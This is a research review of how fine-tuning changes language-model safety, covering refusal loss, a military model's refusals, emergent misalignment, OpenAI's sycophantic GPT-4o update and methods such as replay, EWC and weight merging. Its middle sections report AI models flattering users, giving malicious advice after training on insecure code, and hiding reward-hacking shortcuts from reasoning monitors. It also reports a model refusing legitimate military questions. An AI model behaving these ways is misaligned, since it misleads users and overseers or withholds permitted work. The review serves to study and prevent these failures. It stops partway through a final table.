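Results from newer models are less alarming. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers in earlier studies often chose training settings arbitrarily. They say researchers should choose settings by how well the model performs the new task, and then measure safety, because nobody would deploy a retrained model that performed that task badly.

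They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, with one to eight billion weights each. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and tried four settings for each combination of model and dataset. They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers classified as harmful for the version of each model that scored highest on the new task.

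| Model | Before | After school mathematics | After science questions with reasoning | After one-letter science answers | After true-or-false reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and several are improvements. Averaged over all settings, only the smallest model became more harmful, and the two largest ended about as harmful as they started. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell. The researchers do not know why it fell, but the pattern may partly explain the worse results of 2023, which came from models trained for only one epoch. The models, training method and judge also differed, so the comparison cannot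 show whether the number of epochs mattered.

The two large jumps in the table, to 48.7 and 35.8 per cent, are probably misleading. Both came from training on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. The researchers read the retrained Qwen models' replies to the safety requests and found that many were incoherent, often just one letter. Llama Guard classed many of these as unsafe. A model that replies "C" to a request for bomb-making instructions has lost its ability to hold a conversation as well as its refusal, but it has not given any instructions. The safety score does not distinguish this from willing assistance.

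*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes the same weakness in automated judges, which can class short, repetitive or garbled text as unsafe. Its remedy is a second judge that checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model, and testing the system in the format it will use once deployed.

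Even when the answers are coherent, the choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-weight Llama was safer than before on one of the four benchmarks and less safe on another. A second judge checked whether the model complied, not whether the answer was harmful. Its figures were usually higher, because a model can answer a dangerous request with safe general advice. For the smallest Llama trained on Alpaca, compliance rose overall between the first and fifth epochs while harmfulness fell.

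Automated judges are harder to use for organisations with unusual rules. A hospital's chatbot, for example, may have to discuss lethal doses with pharmacists but not with patients. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most automated judges became much less accurate when researchers gave them a modified definition of safety. A judge given the hospital's rules may therefore still fail to apply them.

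### The order of training, and who bears the loss

Developers usually train a model to be safe before a customer trains it to do a job. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, compared this order with its reverse. They used three safety tasks and three ordinary question-answering tasks, each with 2,261 examples, and repeated every run three times. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 before any chat or refusal training, because refusals would have complicated the measurements. Their results therefore cover constraints such as recognising abuse and avoiding stereotypes, but not refusal itself.

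In all nine pairings, the safety task lost more accuracy when it came first than the ordinary task did when it came first. Safety tasks lost 17.9 percentage points on average, and ordinary tasks lost 3.8. The table shows the loss for each safety task.

| Safety task, learned first | After ARC (multiple choice) | After CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | After CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
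| ToxiGen: is this statement toxic or not? | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| BBQ: multiple-choice questions that test for social bias | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| SaFeRDialogues: respond well to criticism of an unsafe remark | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

Performance on ToxiGen, a task with two possible answers, fell most after training on the new task that also had two. Performance on BBQ, which is multiple-choice, fell most after training on the new multiple-choice tasks. Performance on the free-form dialogue task fell little after training on any of the new tasks. This would make sense if tasks with the same answer format rely on many of the same weights but need different outputs. Three safety tasks are too few to establish that, and the dialogue task also used a different scoring method.

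Ung and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from where the first task left them. If training on the first task has nearly finished, then approximately

increase in the first task's loss ≤ ½ × sharpness × (distance the weights move)²

Sharpness here means the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. When a task is sharp, even a small change in the weights can raise its loss steeply. ToxiGen and BBQ were markedly sharper than the ordinary tasks, but the dialogue task was not. Across the six tasks, sharpness accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in average forgetting. The other factor in the formula is the distance that the weights move, which whoever does the retraining can control. Halving that distance cuts the limit on the damage to a quarter, and in the experiments a lower learning rate on the second task did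 reduce forgetting.

The loss also varied by social group. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 groups, and accuracy fell furthest on statements about Muslims, whichever ordinary task the models learned second. In the worst case, it fell 10.09 points more than the average drop of 38 points. Statements about Jewish and Native American people were among the five worst affected each time. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were consistently among the four worst affected of nine categories.

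An average can easily hide a large loss in one category. Suppose a moderation system checks equal numbers of posts about ten groups, and after retraining it misses an additional 20 per cent of the abuse aimed at one of them. The overall figure moves by only two points, which an engineer might well accept. The losses of 2023 were also uneven, and worst for malware and fraud, so someone has to check each category separately.

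Much of the lost behaviour came back quickly when the researchers retrained the models on 5 per cent of the original safety data. Safety performance returned nearly to its earlier level, and performance on the ordinary task fell only slightly.

### A military model that went on refusing

EdgeRunner AI builds language models that soldiers can run on a laptop without a network connection. It made EdgeRunner 20B by retraining gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The retraining used 1.6 million military records, a very large number by the standards of the studies above, yet the refusals survived almost intact.

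FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested both versions in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The original model refused 97.0 per cent of them and EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 per cent. Both models refused 95.3 per cent of a further 1,047 questions written by another language model.

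Refusals can weaken somewhat with little change in rates this close to 100 per cent. A model that was very likely to refuse a question could become much less certain and still refuse it, just as the model in Su and Zhang's experiments could lose most of its margin on a fact before getting it wrong. A third set, of 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, is more informative because the original model refused fewer of them. The refusal rate on this set fell from 78.5 to 77.4 per cent.

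The scoring was also more careful than usual. The researchers searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", then used a judge model to classify only the answers containing one as refusals, evasions or admissions of ignorance. When they tried the judge alone, it marked many complete answers as refusals, typically because the violent subject matter triggered its own safety training. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6 per cent of the time.

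This result was unwelcome to EdgeRunner AI, which regards the veterans' questions as legitimate and wants its models to answer them. Its developers later removed refusals on purpose, which raised the share of the 221 questions answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered scores on other military tasks by about 2 per cent on average.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the original retraining. Language models turned military documents and websites into questions and answers, and another model checked their quality. After more than 40 full training runs to find good settings, the developers settled on a learning rate of 0.000001, batches of 1,536 sequences per step, and ten epochs. The 2023 experiments on Llama-2 used a learning rate 20 times higher and batches of 128.

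They chose these settings to do well on military questions without harming the model's general abilities, and they largely succeeded. They compared the new model with the original on six general tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant decline, in school mathematics at the lowest level. With a 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about one such result in 18. Higher learning rates did badly even on the new task. In otherwise matching runs, multiplying the rate by ten raised the error on a 5,000-question military test from 13 per cent above the final model's to 128 per cent above it.

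Neither paper explains why the refusals survived, but the training method suggests possible reasons. The most obvious are the low learning rate and large batches, since both reduced the damage in the 2023 experiments. Another is that gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the training records contained only questions and answers. If the model decides whether to refuse while it is reasoning, the records contained no examples that would directly change that step. The developers tried adding artificial reasoning to the records, but it made performance worse.

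The records also used a different layout from users' questions. The developers found that this did less damage to the model's reasoning, and it may have protected the refusals too. Or gpt-oss-20b may have had unusually robust refusals, as Gemma did on the messenger summaries. To find out which of these mattered, someone would have to repeat the training, changing one at a time.

The refusals survived retraining on 1.6 million records about military matters, so training on data that closely resembles refused topics is probably not enough to destroy refusals.

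The company's other model, EdgeRunner Medium, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2. It refused only 33.8 per cent of the veterans' questions. That could be because retraining removed most of the original model's refusals, or because the original rarely refused such questions. The published results do not include the original model, so nobody can calculate retention from them.

### Conditions that raise or lower the risk

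Of the factors that affect whether refusals survive retraining, the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, has the most consistent evidence. Higher rates generally increased the loss of refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2023 and by Ung and colleagues, and the military model that kept its refusals was trained with an exceptionally low rate. An organisation that copies its settings from a tutorial, or picks them only for speed, takes a larger risk than one that searches for the gentlest settings that still teach the new task.

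The starting model matters about as much. Fine-tuning on the same messenger summaries raised Llama-2's harmful answers by 22 points but left Gemma almost unchanged, and models that started with little refusal training kept the least of their refusal behaviour. A team with a choice of models could briefly fine-tune each one on a sample of its own data and compare refusals before choosing, though harmfulness may peak early in training and then fall.

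A narrow answer format is a warning sign, because training a model to reply with single letters can badly damage its ordinary replies, including refusals, and the usual judges will misreport the result. Training data that resembles the original refusal examples probably adds some risk, but the measured effect is small and most organisations cannot check for it.

Harmless content is weak evidence that a model's refusals will survive retraining on a dataset. Alpaca contains nothing that a reviewer would think of removing, yet retraining on it caused some of the worst losses of refusals in these studies.

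## Watching for changes that the new task did not ask for

Organisations that retrain a model usually test the new skill, and careful ones also test refusals. But retraining can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to either. Researchers who trained a model to write faulty code found that it also recommended hiring a hitman. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT, partly to make better use of feedback, the chatbot began to flatter its users. Tests therefore need to cover much more than the subject of the new training data.

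### Faulty code and malicious advice

In the best-known case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or warning. The retrained model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new requests, as it had been trained to do.

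The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers left out incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways that the developers never intended. Some praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested that a user fed up with their husband have him killed. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers first published this result in February 2025 and named the effect emergent misalignment.

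The rate was about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. In later experiments on open models, it also rose with size in most model families. A trial run on a small model could therefore miss a problem that appears in the large one.

To find the cause, Betley and colleagues trained other models on altered versions of the data. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. They concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers, because insecure code is malicious when the assistant slips it to a trusting user but not when the user requests it for a lesson.

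Data other than code can also do this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In every field, wrong answers caused broad misalignment and correct answers did not. Subtle mistakes, which a reviewer would find harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

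A few mistakes in a large dataset are probably not enough to cause misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of secure and insecure code, misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. When they used wrong answers written by people instead of by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the retrained model was also slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. An organisation with mostly sound data faces less risk than the hitman example suggests, though nobody has established a safe proportion of bad examples for every kind of data.

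### Does training change the model's character?

A language model learns from text about all sorts of people, including villains, and can imitate them. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that training on malicious answers makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious character, or persona, whatever the subject. In terms of the formula in the first section, a coding request and a seemingly unrelated question about marriage overlap because both answers depend on weights that affect which character the model imitates.

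Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features they selected 1,000 that had become more active after training on wrong answers, and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten with the most effect on misalignment. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

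The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training drew on something already in the model.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

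*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. When models trained on such data answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when they answered the same question again as the same character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before any harmful training, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the planned training data in the model's internal representations. After training, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the closer prompt always got the more harmful answer. They used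 the network layer with the strongest correlation in each case, which makes the average look stronger, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

Distance made no difference when Li and colleagues instructed a model to play an evil character, so its large effect after training suggests that training did not simply switch the model to an evil persona. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

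They also tested whether different datasets push a model in the same internal direction. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. This is strong evidence against one malicious trait behind every case, but there could still be several such traits, each affecting many subjects.

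Misalignment may not require malicious intent in the training data either. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models trained on harmless but peculiar tastes. Of their coherent answers, 5.88 per cent were misaligned after training on odd aesthetic preferences and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological ones. These rates are well below GPT-4o's 20 per cent but similar to some from smaller models trained on malicious data.

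Replications have generally reproduced the effect but found it less stable than the early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once and protect against its return, but much of this came from differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned repeatedly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the mismatch to the safe answers generated for that experiment, not to the earlier studies' data. The *Mirage* result therefore does not overturn Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 good examples suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o, but it is a reason to test a repaired model again after any further training.

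As with refusals, the percentages depend on the judge and the questions. Scores from Li and colleagues' automated judge had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate does not show which behaviours changed.

Whichever explanation is right, testers should ask a retrained model questions on unrelated subjects, and should put some of them in the format of the training data. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code increased misalignment in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models to misbehave only when a message contained a particular word, which an ordinary set of test questions would probably not include.

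### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an unwanted change that reached the public. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

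The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update extensively before release:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
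- Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.
- Expert staff held conversations with it and judged how it felt to use.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems. The user trial could not make up for the missing test, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to seek. Some of the experts reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the test scores were good and users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

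The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. Other organisations could sensibly start by checking which of their written rules for a model are not covered by any test.

It is harder to work out afterwards which part of the training caused a change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. If the framework works on large commercial training runs, developers could trace a problem like this to particular rewards.

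### Google's accidental penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant for taking shortcuts, to this written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers.

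Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

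Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by the same 26 per cent. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at first and about 46 out of 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, so a reviewer who searched only the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

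Other kinds of penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to take shortcuts in training. Some were trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original output probabilities. These models took shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. They were less misaligned than models trained without the penalty, so the penalty may have limited the misalignment but made the shortcuts harder to detect.

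### Forgetting, learning the opposite and ceasing to disclose

A retrained model that breaks a constraint may have forgotten it or learned a contrary behaviour. It may also have stopped disclosing violations while committing them at least as often as before, and each of these changes needs a different test.

| Change | Example | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a constraint | Llama-2 answered more harmful requests after training on everyday instructions | Make requests that the model should refuse |
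| Learning a contrary behaviour | GPT-4o gave malicious advice after training on insecure code | Make harmless requests on many subjects |
| Ceasing to disclose | Google's model took more shortcuts without mentioning them | Inspect the finished work and compare it with the model's account |

A refusal test alone would probably have missed the problem with the insecure-code models, because they usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained instead to comply with such requests, and found that they did not become broadly malicious.

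Wang and colleagues provide further evidence that emergent misalignment involves more than forgetting to refuse harmful requests. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse them. Before this training, it scored 7 per cent for misalignment because of a few narrow problems. Training it on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

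Lost knowledge can look like a change in character too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that a wrong answer may mean the model knows less, not that it has become less honest. If a hospital's retrained assistant recommends a dangerous dose, for example, testers could ask it separately for the maximum safe dose. A wrong answer would suggest that the assistant has lost the fact, while a correct one would suggest a problem with how it uses what it knows.

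## Protecting old behaviour during training

Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve old behaviour, because its loss depends only on the new examples. An engineer can protect the old behaviour by adding a term to the loss that grows when that behaviour deteriorates, or by restricting how the weights can change. Several of these methods prevent most of the damage. Which ones an organisation can use depends mainly on whether it has the original training data, or at least the weights.

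### Replay

Replay means mixing examples of the old behaviour into training for the new task. The loss becomes

total loss = new-task loss + λ × replay loss

where λ (lambda) sets how much the old behaviour counts relative to the new task. The two-weight example did something similar when it trained on a and b in turn, which led the weights towards (2, −2), where the model meets both demands.

The share of old data can be small. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, mixing in up to 5 per cent of the original training data. They recommend 1 per cent as a rule of thumb. At that share the models forgot little of the original text and learned the new text about as well as before. The results fit this formula:

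rise in loss on the original text = A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of new text and p is the share of replay. The other letters are constants that differ for each kind of text, and E is small. Replay therefore has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the number of weights by 1 + B × p. For computer code B is 1,512, so 1 per cent replay is like making the model 16 times larger, which divides the main term by about 5. The same calculation gives about 28 for mathematics problems, which are very unlike the original text, and only 2 for Wikipedia.

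These figures measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, not whether it keeps following a constraint. Heavy retraining can also cause some loss even with replay. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a stress test in which a reasoning model lost 36.1 points of accuracy without replay and 3.8 points when two of every 32 training examples came from its earlier training.

### Penalising changes in the model's answers

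The simplest replay loss is the ordinary one, which trains the model to reproduce the answers in the old examples. The alternative is a KL penalty, which compares the retrained model's probabilities with the original model's at each token of those examples:

KL divergence = sum over all possible next tokens of p_old × log(p_old ÷ p_new)

The KL divergence between the original and retrained models is zero if they assign the same probabilities. Suppose the original model opens its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 90 per cent of the time and with a helpful phrase 10 per cent of the time. If retraining shifts both to 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Adding the divergence to the loss pushes the probabilities back towards 90 and 10 per cent.

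A KL penalty needs more compute or storage than ordinary replay because the training program must either run a frozen copy of the original model or store its probabilities in advance. The penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes. In this example, it would penalise the model for refusing more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Replay without the original data

Organisations that download a model rarely get its training data. But a language model can generate text like the text it learned from, and Marek and colleagues found that the generated text works well as replay data.

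Researchers got a model with two million weights to retain all four of its small tasks by freezing a copy of it before each new task and using the copy to generate problems and answers from the earlier tasks. This meant they never had to store any old examples.

A model with 205 million weights was trained on general web text and then fine-tuned on mathematical text. With a KL penalty, replaying generated text protected the model's old performance about as well as replaying the real training data. Ordinary training on the replay text protected it only slightly less well.

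Chatbots are harder to sample from because their later training teaches them to answer users' requests but not to write them. Marek and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, only the marker for the start of a text. It produced passages resembling its original training data, including the title of a clinical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and the start of a Python program.

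They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting, whether it was applied to the generated text or to public training data from a different model, OLMo 3. But ordinary training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no replay. The researchers suggest that ordinary training made the model learn an unfamiliar kind of text as well as Verilog, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. An organisation that replays someone else's data should therefore use a KL penalty.

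Replay need not add much computation to training. In most of these experiments, each batch of replay text was a quarter the size of the batch for the new task. Replay also allowed a higher learning rate, which shortened training.

However, text generated from an opening marker consists mostly of documents, whereas chatbot users have conversations. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *InstructReplay*. They taught new facts about energy or biomedicine to three chat models with about four billion weights each, then gave the models five general tests, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. The training answers were short, and the models began to answer everything briefly. When asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lower-case letters, one model wrote only a single sentence, which contained a capital letter.

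| What the training program replayed | Average drop on the general tests, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 |
| Text generated from the opening marker, with a KL penalty | 9.2 |
| Other people's answers to general instructions, with ordinary training | 7.5 |
| The original model's answers to general instructions, with ordinary training | 3.1 |
| The original model's answers to general instructions, with a KL penalty | 2.4 |

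The models learned the new facts about equally well in every case. For the best method, the original model had to answer 9,600 varied instructions once before training. Replay doubled the number of examples per step, but training on the biomedical facts still took at most 2.2 hours per model on one graphics processor.

For a chatbot, then, using conversations with the model's own answers as replay examples matters more than using a KL penalty in the loss. This is useful to anyone who cannot add the penalty. However, Shi and colleagues did not test refusals, and most of their replay instructions were of the same general kinds as their tests.

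### When a model has no room left

Replay cannot preserve everything if the model lacks the capacity to hold both old and new behaviour. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per weight, so a model with six million weights could store at most about three megabytes. They trained one model of this size on 20 tokens of text per weight and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty to protect their English.

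The model with less training improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was already close to capacity, so it could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, and λ determined how much it lost. In related experiments, a strong penalty prevented small or heavily trained models from reaching the target for the new language. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that started with the same performance, but replay affected forgetting more than size did.

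A shortage of capacity could affect small models designed to run on a phone or a drone. Developers often train such models for a long time, in some cases on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, because the models are cheap to run afterwards. Most of the experiments by Marek and colleagues used models with at most 46 million weights, so they do not show how close any particular commercial model is to its limit. If raising λ protects the old behaviour but stops the model from learning the new task, the model may lack capacity, and a larger one may solve the problem.

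### Restricting how the weights move

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed this loss:

total loss = new-task loss + (λ ÷ 2) × sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares its training penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task. To find a weight's importance, the program measures how strongly a small change in it affects the log-probability of the correct answer, squares the result and averages it over examples of the old task.

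Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on the same digits with the pixels scrambled in a fixed pattern. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. The network learned both tasks with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the earlier task. They also trained a game-playing system on ten Atari games, switching between them. It never learned to play more than one game with ordinary training, but learned several with EWC.

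EWC needs examples of the old task only once, to calculate the importance of each weight. *GAIN* (2026) describes a test that used 64 passages of text per subject for this calculation. A hospital that must delete its patients' scans could calculate the importances first and still protect the old behaviour later. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, name privacy and storage as the main practical objections to replay.

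EWC penalises each weight's movement separately, even when the movements would cancel out in the output. In the two-weight example, the old constraint is an output of 0 on a, which is (1, 1), so both weights are equally important to it. With λ = 1, training on b ends at (1.5, −1), which gives an output of 0.5 instead of 0 on a and 1.5 instead of 2 on b. A larger λ would bring the output on a closer to 0 but move the output on b further from 2. EWC never reaches (2, −2), which gives the correct output on both. Replay can reach it because it penalises errors in the output on a rather than movement of the weights.

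Liu and Chang point out that EWC also protects some weights too little when the network is confident. In a classifier, the importance EWC assigns to the weights that feed the correct answer is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to that answer. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so EWC protects those weights 2,500 times less when the network is almost certain. This may be a serious weakness for refusals, which some models open with nearly the same words every time. Liu and Chang fix the problem by reversing the sign of the network's raw scores while calculating importance, and report much better results than standard EWC on image classification and on models that handle both images and text.

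Results for standard EWC in language models are mostly discouraging. In *GAIN*'s tests on GPT-2 Large, a stronger penalty reduced forgetting but also reduced learning of the new subject. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EWC reduced forgetting but made performance on the new task much worse. EWC may be more useful when added to replay. In *Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025), a study of speech recognition for clinical phone calls, EWC alone raised the error rate on an older test by 4.76 points, while EWC with replay raised it by 2.55 points and gave almost the same accuracy on the new calls.

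Freezing is stricter because the training program does not change the chosen weights at all. It guarantees the old behaviour only if the engineer freezes every weight that the behaviour depends on. In the two-weight model, training on b changes only the first weight, so freezing the second would not help, and freezing the first would make the new task impossible to learn. Freezing only some of the weights can also fail in large networks. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that freezing the layers linked to refusal did not preserve refusals when the researchers trained the remaining layers on harmful data.

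Freezing works reliably when the new task can have its own output. For example, a hospital could freeze a whole network that finds lung tumours and train an additional output layer to find fractures. The tumour results would stay exactly the same, but the new layer could use only what the network already extracts from a scan. *NeST* (2026) instead uses freezing to strengthen an existing behaviour, refusals. It trains only a selected set of neurons linked to safety, freezes everything else, and records which neurons it trained so that developers can strengthen refusals again in later fine-tuned versions.

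### Averaging the old and new weights

An engineer who has already fine-tuned a model can still recover some of the old behaviour by merging the two versions:

merged weights = (1 − s) × old weights + s × new weights

Here s is the share of the new version, between 0 and 1. This takes no extra data or training, so an engineer can try several values of s and test each result.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors, then merged the fine-tuned model with the original. Fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers on one set of dangerous requests from 0 to 30.06 per cent, and merging lowered it to 0.32 per cent. On a second set, the rate rose from 1.22 to 38.85 per cent, then fell to 4.06 per cent. The merged model's medical answers were as close to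 the doctors' answers as the fine-tuned model's were.

In the two-weight example, merging the old and new versions equally gives (1.5, −1), the same poor compromise as EWC. Farn and colleagues got a better result, possibly because damage to refusals grows faster than the distance the weights move, as Ung and colleagues' formula would suggest. Moving the weights partway back could then undo most of the damage while keeping much of what the model learned about the new task.

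Merging helped much less in other cases. After the same medical training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 12.42 per cent of the second set of requests, and merging reduced this to 11.11 per cent. With two more elaborate merging methods, the medical version of Llama gave harmful answers to more than 5 per cent of the first set and more than 23 per cent of the second. All the training data was harmless, and the models had between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. Farn and colleagues chose s only for its performance on the new task, so anyone who wants to protect a constraint would need to test that too before choosing s.

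### Comparing the methods on refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several of these approaches. They considered a company that trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tunes it on data that a customer uploads. They started with a version of Llama 2 that had no refusal training and trained it on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Then they fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or Python code. The methods that used stored examples reused 250 or 500 of the safety examples, or 5 per cent of the customer's data.

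Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful answers, followed by the score on the new task.

| Method | How it works | Mathematics | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
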